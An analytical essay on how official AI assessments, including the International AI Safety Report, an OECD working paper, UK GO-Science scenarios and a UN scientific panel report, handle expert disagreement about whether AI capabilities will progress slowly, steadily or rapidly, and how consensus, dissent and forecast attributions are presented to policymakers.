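# How official AI assessments present expert disagreement over rapid capability growth

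## The assessments and what the experts disagree about

Governments or international bodies commission experts to write official assessments of artificial intelligence (AI), which report on the state of the technology to inform policy. Most cover general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT. Governments use these reports partly to learn how capable AI will be in a few years, but experts disagree about this. Some think progress may stall, others expect it to continue much as it has, and others expect it to accelerate sharply. Those drafting an assessment have to fit all these views into one text that officials can use.

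### The four documents

The International AI Safety Report is the oldest series of the four. It grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government commissioned the first version, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired the series from the start. An interim version appeared in 2024, the first full edition in January 2025, and the second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in February 2026. A team of more than 30 people writes the text. Members of an advisory panel, whom over 30 countries and international organisations nominate, give only technical feedback. Industry reviewers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also comment on a draft. The writers jointly have full discretion over the content, and Bengio as chair has ultimate responsibility for it. They make no specific policy recommendations,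 a limit that came with the commission. Bengio wrote in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the interim report left recommendations out "as requested".

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, produced its own paper in-house. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) set out four scenarios for the end of the decade. They interviewed nine technical experts, and an OECD expert group reviewed the scenarios. It is a working paper, so it gives the opinions of its six authors, not those of the OECD or its member countries. They advise governments only to plan for the full range of trajectories. The OECD also contributed this work to the 2026 Safety Report, which includes the four scenarios in its section on capabilities by 2030.

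The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) published *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026 as a planning tool for civil servants, labelled "not a statement of policy". It built the five scenarios with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The scenarios leave out any intervention by the UK government so that departments can test their own policies against them.

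The newest assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), comes from the panel with the widest membership, 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The panel's charter, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), calls for an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and limited to non-military matters. The Secretary-General proposes the members and the Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country or employer. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The 40 came from a field of more than 2,600, and the Inquirer reported that the Trump administration objected to the "nontransparent way" of choosing them. The members first met in March 2026 and had about three months to write the report, which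 the panel released on 1 July 2026, days before a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva. The panel, not the UN, is responsible for the content.

Some of the same experts contributed to more than one of the four assessments. Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and gave one of the OECD's nine interviews. Six of the other eight interviewees are senior advisers to the Safety Report. Two more senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, sit on the UN panel. Agreement among the four documents therefore amounts to rather less than four independent confirmations.

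In practice, the ban on recommending policy also leaves room for general calls to action. The United Nations panel calls AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf with little oversight, "a step change that demands action". Bengio and colleagues write that regulators "will therefore need to consider frameworks that can adapt". Still, neither group can tell a minister which law to pass. They influence policy mainly by describing the present and the range of possible futures, so the wording of a disagreement matters a great deal in these texts.

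### Fast progress and gradual progress

Most of the dispute is between two views, fast progress and gradual progress. Fast progress is the view that AI capabilities will improve much faster than they have recently, for example because AI speeds up AI research. Gradual progress is the view that they will improve at recent rates or more slowly, held back by limits on data, energy, money or ideas.

Gradual progress at recent rates would still be fast, and those rates have risen. The United Nations panel reproduces an index from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines roughly 40 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. The best systems gained 8.1 points a year on it before April 2024 and 15.3 points a year afterwards. Someone who expects recent rates to continue therefore expects nearly twice the pace that the same forecast would have meant three years ago.

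GO-Science reports that by February 2026 leading models could succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, up from four-minute tasks in March 2024. According to the United Nations panel, the best models now get around 95% right on a test of PhD-level science questions. The panel also reports that top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for general-purpose models, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.

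The forecast depends on several separate questions, so none of this settles what happens next. Bengio and colleagues discuss most of these questions in their section on capabilities by 2030.

### Will computing power, data and algorithms keep growing?

Progress in AI has come from three inputs: compute, the computing power used to train and run models; data, which the models learn from; and algorithms, the methods that turn compute and data into performance. Bengio and colleagues report that compute for the most demanding training runs has grown about fivefold a year and training datasets about 2.5-fold. Better algorithms have made the use of compute two to six times more efficient each year.

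The main reason to expect current growth to continue is that nobody has found a hard physical barrier before about 2030. Analysts who looked at chip manufacturing and energy production concluded that both could support current growth until then. The largest training runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power, and the planned expansion of US electricity supply is probably enough for runs of around 10 gigawatts. The total growth is less clear. The same section of the Safety Report contains a forecast of 125-fold growth in training compute by 2030 and an extrapolation to roughly 3,000-fold. If compute grows fivefold each year, 125-fold growth takes three years and 3,000-fold growth takes about five, so the choice of dates alone can change the estimate more than twentyfold.

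The main reason to expect a slowdown is the cost of training. A frontier training run already costs about $500 million in compute, and the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion. If customers do not pay enough to justify that spending, investors will pull back, and further gains will depend mostly on better algorithms. Data is also a constraint, because the public internet holds roughly ten trillion tokens (word fragments) of high-quality text and developers already train on datasets approaching that size. They can add images, video, or text that models generate, but generated text works best where a computer can check whether it is correct.

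The financial argument for a slowdown has weakened somewhat since February. The United Nations panel puts the annualised revenue of leading AI companies at more than $70 billion in 2026, up from about $2 billion in 2023. But five large technology companies were investing at an annual rate of about $650 billion in early 2026, so revenue is still far from covering the build-out. The panel also names a "double shortage" of energy and high-quality data as a constraint on steady progress, a more pessimistic view of the physical limits than the Safety Report's.

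### Do gains in mathematics and coding carry over?

Much of the improvement since 2024 has come from reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards reasoning that leads to a correct solution. This suits mathematics and programming much better than legal argument, strategic planning or framing a scientific hypothesis, because a computer can check a calculation or run a piece of code.

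People who expect gradual progress see this as a reason to discount the headline scores. Bengio and colleagues note that most evidence for the reasoning techniques comes from mathematics and programming. Even in programming, the test tasks leave out much of what makes real work hard, such as incomplete information and coordination with other people or systems. Hobbs and colleagues add that gains from this kind of training appear to generalise less well than gains from pretraining, the older method in which a model learns to predict the next word from a large body of text.

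On the other side, models already score above PhD-level experts on some science tests, and extrapolating from these scores suggests research-level performance in specialised sciences within a few years. Developers might also get around the checking problem by training a separate model to judge answers in fields where no automatic check exists, if judging an answer turns out to be easier than producing one. Bengio and colleagues describe this as largely theoretical.

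Forecasts in mathematics are already out of date. In a Forecasting Research Institute study cited by the Safety Report, experts gave even odds that AI would reach 75% by 2030 on the undergraduate-level problems of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark. The United Nations panel records a best score of 88% in 2026 on the benchmark's first three tiers. This is good evidence that the experts underestimated how fast AI would progress in mathematics, but weak evidence about whether that progress carries over to other fields, since mathematics is where everyone expected these methods to work.

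### Does AI research automation create a feedback loop?

The argument for fast progress depends most on AI research automation, the use of AI systems to develop better ones. If each advance speeds up research, and faster research brings the next advance sooner, growth compounds. Bengio and colleagues write that decades of progress could happen in years in such a case.

The counterargument is that faster coding does not shorten every step of research. Researchers work towards ambiguous goals, and it can take a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm has improved a model. Experiments also need compute, which stays scarce however many automated researchers there are. Hobbs and colleagues add that new ideas may become harder to find as the easiest ones run out.

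The 2026 Safety Report's evidence, which dates from before December 2025, is mixed. On a benchmark of AI research engineering, AI agents beat human experts at two-hour tasks but had lower success rates at eight-hour ones. The United Nations panel, citing similar results in July, treats them as a minimum because models have improved since. The panel also mentions reports that AI developers generate 75% of their new code with AI. That figure shows heavy use but not how much faster research is going, because code is only one part of the work and AI tools do not always speed up coding. Hobbs and colleagues cite randomised trials in which the tools sped programmers up by 26% in one case and slowed experienced ones down by about 20% in another.

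Bengio and colleagues describe a small pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, while superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction, gave 8%. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% on the assumption that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. So at least part of their doubt was about whether AI would get that good at research, rather than about what would follow if it did.

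### Does deployment keep up with capability?

An AI system may be able to do a job years before anyone relies on it. Medical AI that matches human diagnosis in research settings often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and the training of doctors. Bengio and colleagues also point to small and medium-sized firms, which employ 60% of the world's workers and often lack the expertise or money to adopt AI. Some researchers conclude that organisations and regulators need years to adapt, however capable the technology is. Others look at programming, where AI assistants spread widely within one to four years of release, and expect other sectors to move just as quickly once firms see their competitors benefiting.

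Strictly speaking, this disagreement is about AI's effects rather than its capability. The United Nations panel separates the technology from access, adoption and economic results, and GO-Science treats capability and adoption as separate uncertainties. The distinction matters in economics. The UN panel cites a large survey of economists, AI researchers and other forecasters in which most of the disagreement remained even when respondents assumed the same pace of AI progress, because they disagreed about how labour markets would absorb AI.

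Deployment does affect capability in one way, through the revenue that supports further investment, which slow adoption reduces. Research automation depends much less on outside adoption, because AI companies can use their own tools without waiting for hospitals or small firms to do so.

### Why the labels are bundles

The questions are separate, so an expert's answer to one does not determine their answer to the next. In the OECD's interviews, for example, Hobbs and colleagues found broad agreement that AI would keep improving at short reasoning problems of the kind found in exams, but disagreement about whether the improvement would extend to long-term planning in complex, changing environments.

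Suppose two of these experts both expect exam scores to keep rising. One thinks the same methods will lead to systems that can run a research project for a month, and so considers automated research within reach and expects fast progress. The other thinks long-term planning needs a new idea, and so expects gradual progress. Even if scores rose every year until 2030, neither would have a reason to change their mind, because both expect the rise. A trial of AI on month-long projects would be much more informative.

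The labels also hide differences over timing. Some of the experts the OECD consulted expect relatively slow progress up to 2030 but still expect AI to match or exceed human abilities in most areas in later decades. Others who expect slow progress doubt that AI will reach that level even then. An official told only that both groups expect gradual progress would learn something about the next four years but very little about whether to prepare for AI that capable in later decades.

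## What consensus means in these documents and where dissent goes

Officials give weight to a statement in an official assessment because experts support it. How many experts support it, and how firmly, depends on how the assessment was written, and this differs a good deal between assessments.

### Unanimity, broad agreement and a chair's text

Unanimity means that every member of a group accepts every sentence of its report. The summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) come close to this, because governments approve them line by line. Groups often reach unanimity by weakening a sentence until nobody objects to it, so unanimous statements tend to be cautious.

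Broad agreement means only that each member accepts most of the text, so the panel may still be split on a particular claim. Suppose 40 experts sign a report that contains 100 claims, and each of them rejects five. Everyone accepts 95% of the report, so "broad agreement" is a fair description. But the 200 rejections could all fall on the same ten claims, with half the panel rejecting each one, and the report would look no different to an outsider. Some clustering is likely, since experts tend to disagree about the same few questions, including the pace of AI progress.

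In a chair's text, the chair alone decides the wording after reviewers comment. Readers can tell that the chair considers the text a fair summary and that critics could object, but not whether the critics were satisfied. The advantage is that the chair can describe a dispute without asking either side to concede.

All of these procedures allow a group to report that its members disagree. Forty experts who cannot agree on how fast AI will improve can still unanimously approve a sentence that says so and describes the main views. The need for consensus is therefore not enough to explain why an assessment would leave such a sentence out.

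### What the disclaimers claim

According to its disclaimer, the United Nations panel's report represents "a broad consensus among its members" and "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "not unanimous". The panel describes one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings, but not how it settled disputed passages or how many members had reservations.

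The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a more explicit procedure for the panel. Reports would include notes of dissenting opinions, and an advisory council could amend the text and approve the final report, by a two-thirds majority if it could not reach consensus. The Preliminary Report contains no dissenting notes and no record of a vote.

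The rules for the first two versions of the International AI Safety Report, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), gave its chair, Bengio, the final decision on the scope, the membership of the writing group and the wording. Yet both versions carry a disclaimer that the report "does not represent the views of the Chair" or of any particular contributor. Read literally, this means that nobody, including Bengio, is on record as believing any given sentence. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues softened the wording to "does not necessarily represent".

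Such a disclaimer allows people with opposed views to work on the same text. The 2026 writing group includes Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, who has argued that AI research automation could lead to an explosion in capabilities. It also includes Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who, with Arvind Narayanan, has argued that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to arrive. Although neither could sign the other's forecast, both can help write a fair description of the evidence, as long as nobody takes their names as endorsements.

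Contributors to the earlier versions also admitted that they disagreed among themselves. "We continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", they wrote in the interim report, and Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, kept the statement almost unchanged. They did not list the questions. In a foreword to the 2025 edition, the French and British ministers responsible for AI were slightly more specific, noting that experts still disagreed about AI's trajectory. The ministers also promised to continue the effort "to drive global scientific consensus", so the sponsors plainly hoped that the disagreement would shrink. The page that introduces the 2026 edition has no comparable admission.

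The OECD working paper makes the most modest claim, since it gives only the opinions of its six authors. GO-Science does not need a consensus for its five scenarios, because officials can plan for a scenario without anyone believing it will happen.

### Where the Safety Report puts dissent

The UK government rules treat disagreement among experts in general differently from disagreement among the report's own advisers, the Expert Advisory Panel. The main text should explain "where and why there is disagreement in the wider expert community". When panel members disagree, the chair and the secretariat try to reach consensus, and if they fail, the chair decides. Panel members then see a near-final version, and any who still object can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

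Only the panel members, whom governments and international organisations nominated, have this right. The rules do not extend it to the writers or the senior advisers, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Daron Acemoglu and Narayanan. So the procedure records the panel members' objections but leaves out many of the researchers whose disagreement about the pace of AI would be the most informative.

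One panel member, Ireland's nominee Ciarán Seoighe, used the right in the first version. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) has two entries, both his, on a page headed "Differing views" between the chair's closing note and the glossary. In one, he objected that the tone was "excessively negative". He warned that readers might conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might then take the report less seriously. In the other, he asked for future versions to cover the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and the information people rely on. He also called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

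Neither entry is about how fast AI will improve. The experts' split on that question is in the executive summary, where the writers attribute the opposing views to unnamed groups. This is a much better place for it than page 86, but because the experts are unnamed, no individual is accountable for either view.

The January 2025 edition, which came under the same rules, has no section for differing views, and neither does the 2026 edition. Readers cannot tell whether no panel member had a serious objection left, the writers dealt with the objections in revision, or some members did not think an appendix worth the trouble. Seoighe's point about human rights got an answer of a kind in 2026, when Bengio and colleagues narrowed the report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left broader concerns, including human rights, to other assessments such as the UN's.

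Governments can also express dissent by leaving, which is even harder to interpret. The United States had a nominee on the advisory panel for the first two versions. It is the only country or organisation from the 2025 panel missing from the list in the 2026 edition, which gives no reason. Readers cannot tell from its absence which findings, if any, the US government disputes.

### One path in the UN report

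The United Nations panel says its mandate is to document "scientific evidence, consensus and disagreements", along with the most urgent gaps in knowledge, so its Preliminary Report is a good test of how a consensus document presents the dispute over whether AI progress will be fast or gradual.

The panel presents disagreement well on some other subjects. It notes that forecasts of AI's economic effects "span an order of magnitude" and then lists them. At the low end, AI adds less than 1% over ten years to total factor productivity, a measure of how efficiently an economy uses labour and capital. In the middle, gross domestic product is 5% to 7% higher after the same period. At the high end is a scenario of full automation, in which output grows tenfold while real wages fall sharply. The panel also gives the median forecast for the United States from economists in the large survey it cites,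 which is that AI will add about 1.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth by 2030, or up to 2 points if AI advances rapidly. On elections, it reports that some experts link recent cases to AI-enabled interference and that others contest this.

Its treatment of AI's future capabilities is quite different. Under the heading "Possible future artificial intelligence trajectories", the panel describes a single sequence:

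- In the short term, AI developers build larger models, reasoning models enter the mainstream, and early agents handle real-world tasks.
- In the medium term, AI systems reason about causes, networks of agents work together, and AI combines with robotics. Tools for understanding how models work mature, and so do the rules for governing them.
- In the long term come "self-organizing and self-improving agents, exponential acceleration of the technology", an economy in which AI is deeply embedded, and convergence with quantum computing and biotechnology.

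The section includes no alternative in which progress levels off or continues at the current pace without a feedback loop, and it gives no dates or probabilities for the stages. Its main takeaway omits even the word "possible" and presents the field as advancing "towards orchestrated agentic networks and, ultimately, self-improving systems".

The rest of the report contains only traces of another view. The panel mentions shortages of energy and data as a drag on steady progress, but does not say where that might lead. It notes that "some forecasters" expect AI's role in writing code to speed up progress, but does not say what others expect. One projection about agents depends on the current rate of improvement continuing. The economic survey's rapid-progress scenario implies there were slower ones, but the panel does not describe them.

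The pace of progress is also missing from the panel's list of evidence gaps, the areas where it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". There are seven:

- productivity across the whole economy
- the labour market
- chemical and biological misuse
- the environment
- the AI supply chain
- the effectiveness of governance instruments
- effects on individuals and societies

Even in its entry on productivity, the panel attributes the differences between forecasts to assumptions about adoption and the creation of new tasks, not to assumptions about how capable AI will become. The panel also does not include the pace of progress among the topics it names for its planned thematic briefs, which include the environment, child safety and governance instruments.

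There are several innocent explanations for this. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had about three months, and it covered seven broad subjects in fewer than 50 pages. Its passage on trajectories is less than a page long, whereas the 2026 Safety Report has 12 pages on capabilities by 2030. The panel calls its seven gaps "example areas", so the list was not meant to be complete. The report is also preliminary, and the panel describes it as the beginning of its work. The next annual report is due to inform a UN meeting in May 2027.

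Alternatively, the panel may not have intended the passage as a forecast of speed. Without dates, it can be read as the order in which technologies will arrive, and someone who expects gradual progress could accept that order if "long-term" means 2070. This may be how 40 people came to agree on it. If so, they agreed on the wording without agreeing on the forecast, and the passage doesn't help an official who needs to know whether the long term begins in five years or fifty.

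The UN panel probably left out the dispute mainly because it was short of time and space, and nothing in its report suggests that a member objected and was overruled. But lack of space doesn't fully excuse the omission. The 2026 Safety Report acknowledges the dispute in one sentence of about 40 words, which allows for progress slowing, continuing or accelerating by 2030. The UN panel cites that report repeatedly and has the same chair, so its members almost certainly knew about this range of possibilities. They had room for a similar sentence and for an eighth item in their list of gaps.

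### Beatty's argument about masked disagreement

*Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), by the philosopher John Beatty, examines how a group of experts can come to present more agreement than it has. Beatty studied a panel of geneticists that the US National Academy of Sciences convened in the mid-1950s to assess the hereditary damage from radiation. The geneticists recommended a limit on the public's exposure, although their own estimates of the damage varied widely. Beatty found that concern for their credibility and authority influenced how much of the disagreement they made public.

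The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A group can accept a statement jointly without each member believing it. The members only have to agree to let it stand as the group's position. Beatty takes this idea from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert.
2. Once they have done so, they owe it to one another not to contradict the statement in public, or at least to make clear that they are speaking for themselves when they do.
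3. Groups have reasons to do this that have nothing to do with the evidence. For example, they may fear that policymakers will ignore experts who disagree in public.
4. Outsiders tend to take a joint statement as a sign that the members each reached the same conclusion, and trust it more for that reason.
5. A joint statement can therefore suggest agreement that does not exist. The people it misleads are not experts themselves, so they are badly placed to notice.

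Some of these steps apply better than others to the UN report. The second is weak there because the members serve in a personal capacity and the disclaimer leaves them free to disagree in public. There is no evidence for the third, that the panel left out the dispute over pace to protect its authority. Beatty's argument therefore gives readers a reason to be careful but doesn't justify accusing anyone.

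People repeat a report's findings without its disclaimer, so the fourth step can hold even though the disclaimer warns readers not to assume that everyone agrees with everything. The press release that the United Nations (2026) issued at the launch does not mention that the consensus was broad but not unanimous. In it, Secretary-General António Guterres called the report's message "clear". Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN official who coordinates the panel's secretariat, described the realities in the report as "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". An official who read only the release would think that the 40 scientists agreed.

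### The case for joint statements

A joint statement can give governments a common starting point for negotiation, which a collection of individual opinions does not. A 2024 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argues from the experience of climate change that a shared, science-based picture of reality is an important first step towards collective action. If each government could choose its own experts, negotiators would spend their time arguing about the facts. The paper carries its own disclaimer that authorship "does not imply agreement with every point".

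A joint statement can also deserve more trust than the opinions that went into it, because it has survived criticism from people who wanted it to say something else. Beatty himself later developed a version of this view with Alfred Moore in *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010). They argued that a lack of unanimity is not a good reason to doubt a group of scientists, and that members who remain unconvinced may still accept a position as the group's if their objections got a fair hearing. This argument supports joint statements but not hiding the dissent, because outsiders can't judge whether a minority had a fair hearing unless they know it existed.

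A more worrying objection is that people who benefit from delay can exploit any published dissent. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway described in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) how the tobacco industry, and later opponents of climate policy, used a few sceptical scientists to make settled findings look uncertain. A lone objection in an appendix can get as much coverage as the finding everyone else accepts. Giving numbers would partly address this. If a panel reported that 37 of its 40 members accepted a finding, it would be much harder to present the panel as evenly split.

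This objection is strongest where nearly all experts agree, as they do that tobacco is harmful. Experts disagree about how fast AI will improve, and the 2026 Safety Report treats both a slowdown and a dramatic acceleration as plausible. A panel that leaves out one of these possibilities cannot claim to be protecting a settled finding from a fringe view. The UN panel could have polled its own members. Even a rough count of how many expected progress to slow, continue or accelerate by 2030 would have been more informative to governments than the single sequence.

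### A dissent that most readers missed

Printing a dissent is not enough, as the US intelligence agencies found in 2002. Their National Intelligence Estimates give the agencies' joint view, and any agency that disagrees can include its objection under its own name. In the October 2002 estimate on Iraq, most agencies judged that Saddam Hussein's government had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research disagreed. It saw no persuasive evidence of a coherent effort to do so, and it declined to guess when Iraq might have a bomb. This objection appeared at the end of the key judgments, the part of the estimate busy readers were most likely to see. In an annex, the bureau also called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa highly dubious.

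Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, later cited the dissents in explaining why he had voted against authorising the war. But the Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond the five-page summary. White House officials said in 2003 that neither President Bush nor Condoleezza Rice, his national security adviser, had read the whole estimate. Bush had used the claim about African uranium in his State of the Union address that January.

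The bureau was right about the nuclear programme, which investigators later concluded had ended in 1991. But a judgment printed without a dissent could still be wrong. The agencies, including the bureau, had wrongly agreed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

The public received even less information than Congress. In October 2002 the Central Intelligence Agency released an unclassified version of the estimate, which stated that "most analysts" believed Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Senate intelligence committee concluded in 2004 that removing caveats from this version had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public. The phrase "most analysts" was accurate, but it left out who disagreed and why, so readers could not judge whether to take the minority seriously.

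## Attributing views to groups of experts

Official assessments of AI use phrases similar to "most analysts", which appears in the public version of the 2002 estimate on Iraq. When writers cannot settle a dispute, they can report that some experts hold one view and others hold another. Bengio and colleagues do this in the 2026 Safety Report when they introduce the outlook to 2030. "Some expect that current training techniques will plateau", they write, or that bottlenecks in data and energy will limit progress. "Yet others think that progress will accelerate further", because AI systems will help with AI research.

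A sentence like "Some experts expect a plateau" stays true whoever turns out to be right about AI, which is why people who disagree as much as Davidson and Kapoor can write it together. But it contains little information, because it is accurate whether three researchers expect a plateau or three thousand do.

### What a full attribution would contain

To judge how much weight a reported view deserves, an official would need to know:

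- who holds it, by name or at least by profession
- how many people hold it, and out of how many
- how the writers or survey organisers chose those people
- their reasons
- their stake in the matter, such as a job at an AI company
- what evidence would change their minds

It is easy to overlook how experts were selected, but a count of their views means little without that information. If nine out of ten speakers at a conference on AI risk expect rapid progress, that may only reflect who gets invited to speak. An expert's stake in the outcome is harder to interpret, because people with a stake can also know more. Employees of AI companies have seen models that nobody else has, and they also benefit when investors believe that progress will be fast.

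The last item is probably the most useful for planning, since it gives an official something to watch for, but it is hard to guess from the outside. Epoch AI's review of how well forecasters predicted AI progress in 2025 contrasts Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that the most advanced AI is still decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmark scores reveal about progress towards human-level AI, so a new record on a benchmark would do little to narrow their disagreement. Among forecasters generally, though, those who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher scores, so for many people the scores are at least part of the dispute.

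### How the Safety Report's passages compare

The table scores three passages on the pace of progress from the 2026 Safety Report and one from the January 2025 edition. The January 2025 edition reports that different experts supported the possibility of slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress. It attributes this disagreement largely to differing views on whether developers could keep advancing by scaling up and refining existing methods or would need new breakthroughs.

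| | "Some expect ... yet others think" (2026) | Pilot study on acceleration (2026) | Forecast for a mathematics test (2026) | Slow, rapid or extremely rapid (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | No | By type of forecaster | Only "experts" | No |
| How many | No | No | No | No |
| How chosen | No | No | No | No |
| Reasons | Yes, briefly | No | No | Partly |
| Stake | No | No | No | No |
| What would change their minds | No | One condition | No | Partly |

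The 2026 edition is better in one respect, because it draws on surveys that asked experts for numerical estimates. But Bengio and colleagues present these estimates separately from experts' reasons. They write that some experts expect a feedback loop from AI research, and three pages later that some forecasters put a 20% chance on a large acceleration. They don't say whether the forecasters based that estimate on the feedback loop.

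In the main sentence, Bengio and colleagues also cite two references for the claim that progress will accelerate and none for the claim that it will plateau. They discuss the bottlenecks at length later, so this is not a sign of bias. But an official who wanted to ask a researcher why they expect a plateau would not find a name in that passage.

The assessments partly disclose commercial interests elsewhere, by marking references from AI companies with an asterisk. This helps with published work, but it can't help with a view attributed only to "some" experts.

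### Many experts belong to no camp

Dividing experts into camps assumes that each has a settled view. The best evidence on whether they do comes from a monthly survey begun in June 2025 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers the first three rounds, which drew on 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

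When the institute asks about a quantity, such as a test score in 2030, most questions require three numbers from each person. The middle number is one that the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. The person also gives a low number, with a 25% chance that the outcome will be below it, and a high number, with a 25% chance that it will be above. The researchers can then separate two kinds of spread, because the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) splits exactly into two parts:

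*total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's mean forecasts*

Suppose one expert expects a score of 60 and another expects 80, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance within each forecast is 100. The two means are each 10 points from their average of 70, so the variance between them is also 100. Disagreement therefore accounts for half of the total variance of 200, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half.

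Across all the forecasting questions that allowed people to express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation and experts' own uncertainty for 49%. The statement "Some expect a plateau, others expect acceleration" describes only the disagreement. An expert who puts a 30% chance on a plateau and a 25% chance on acceleration could be counted in neither group or in both.

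Dividing experts into two camps also leaves out those who expect moderate progress. Murphy and colleagues asked panellists to predict how the panel would vote at the end of 2030 on whether progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. In the slow scenario, it is a capable assistant that rarely solves difficult problems in a new way. On average, experts predicted that 23% of the panel would choose rapid and 28% slow, which leaves about half for moderate. These figures are predicted shares of a vote rather than probabilities, since an expert who was certain of moderate progress might still expect a few panellists to vote differently. The institute changed its wording after critics pointed out the difference.

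Identifying experts by profession would add little, since the differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists were small and rarely statistically significant. The panellists' reasons distinguished them better. On mathematics, for example, optimists pointed out that a computer can check the answers, while pessimists thought that good training data was too scarce, and one mathematician was "deeply skeptical of LLMs ever being able to excel at complex math". An official could check a year later whether either argument had held up, which isn't possible when a report attributes a view only to "some experts".

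### The pilot study behind 20% and 8%

In the Safety Report, AI forecasting experts estimate a 20% chance of a dramatic acceleration, and superforecasters estimate 8%. Both estimates come from a pilot that METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran with the Forecasting Research Institute (METR, 2025). METR published the results in August 2025 without stating when the participants answered.

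The pilot had 18 participants, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters. METR invited the experts for their experience in AI research or in forecasting AI. All eight had some experience forecasting AI trends. One had a doctorate in computer science, another a master's degree in a relevant area, and three more had done research in machine learning. METR states that these experts do not represent AI experts in general. Bengio and colleagues call the work a pilot but do not mention any of this, so a reader could easily assume that it had a few hundred participants.

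Participants estimated the chance that, at some point before 2029, "effective compute" would grow as much in two years as it had between the start of 2018 and the start of 2024. Effective compute counts both hardware and improvements in methods. To compare an old model with a new one, the forecaster asks how much more computing power developers would have needed to match the new model using the old methods. If developers use twice the computing power and their methods need half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold.

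This is a demanding threshold. Multiplying the Safety Report's growth rates for computing power and efficiency shows that effective compute has grown roughly 10- to 30-fold a year. Over six years, that compounds to between a million-fold and about 700 million-fold. Fitting that growth into two years would require at least a thousandfold increase each year. "Six years of progress in two" is a fair summary, but it makes the threshold sound much less demanding.

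The definition doesn't specify a cause, either. Effective compute would also grow faster if companies bought many more chips. Both groups thought this unlikely and expected any acceleration to come mainly from improvements developers make after a model's initial training. That is consistent with AI research automation, the topic under which Bengio and colleagues discuss the pilot, but forecasting acceleration doesn't mean forecasting that automation will cause it.

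### Whose estimate is the 18%?

Bengio and colleagues add that "forecasters' estimates increased to 18%" if AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. They do not specify which forecasters. A reader who took the word to mean all the participants would conclude, oddly, that the experts' estimate had "increased" from 20% to 18%. METR gives separate figures:

| Median chance of the acceleration | AI forecasting experts | Superforecasters |
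|---|---|---|
| With no condition | 20% | 8% |
| If AI does better than humans on open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The 18% figure therefore comes only from the superforecasters. The experts hardly changed their estimates, and the gap between the groups shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5. METR concludes that seeing whether AI can compete with people on such projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. A full attribution should include these details, but the Safety Report omits most of them.

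The medians cannot show why the experts' estimates did not change, because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the other. A single forecaster whose estimate stays at about 20% must either be almost sure that AI will reach that level on research projects or think that reaching it makes little difference. The second view would undermine the idea that research ability drives acceleration.

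METR also tried other conditions. Excellent scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take people about a day, would have changed neither group's forecasts much, since many participants already expected AI to master the benchmark by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the pilot's experts would consider a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters would be much more sceptical. An official who wants an early warning should therefore pay more attention to long, open-ended projects than to day-long tests.

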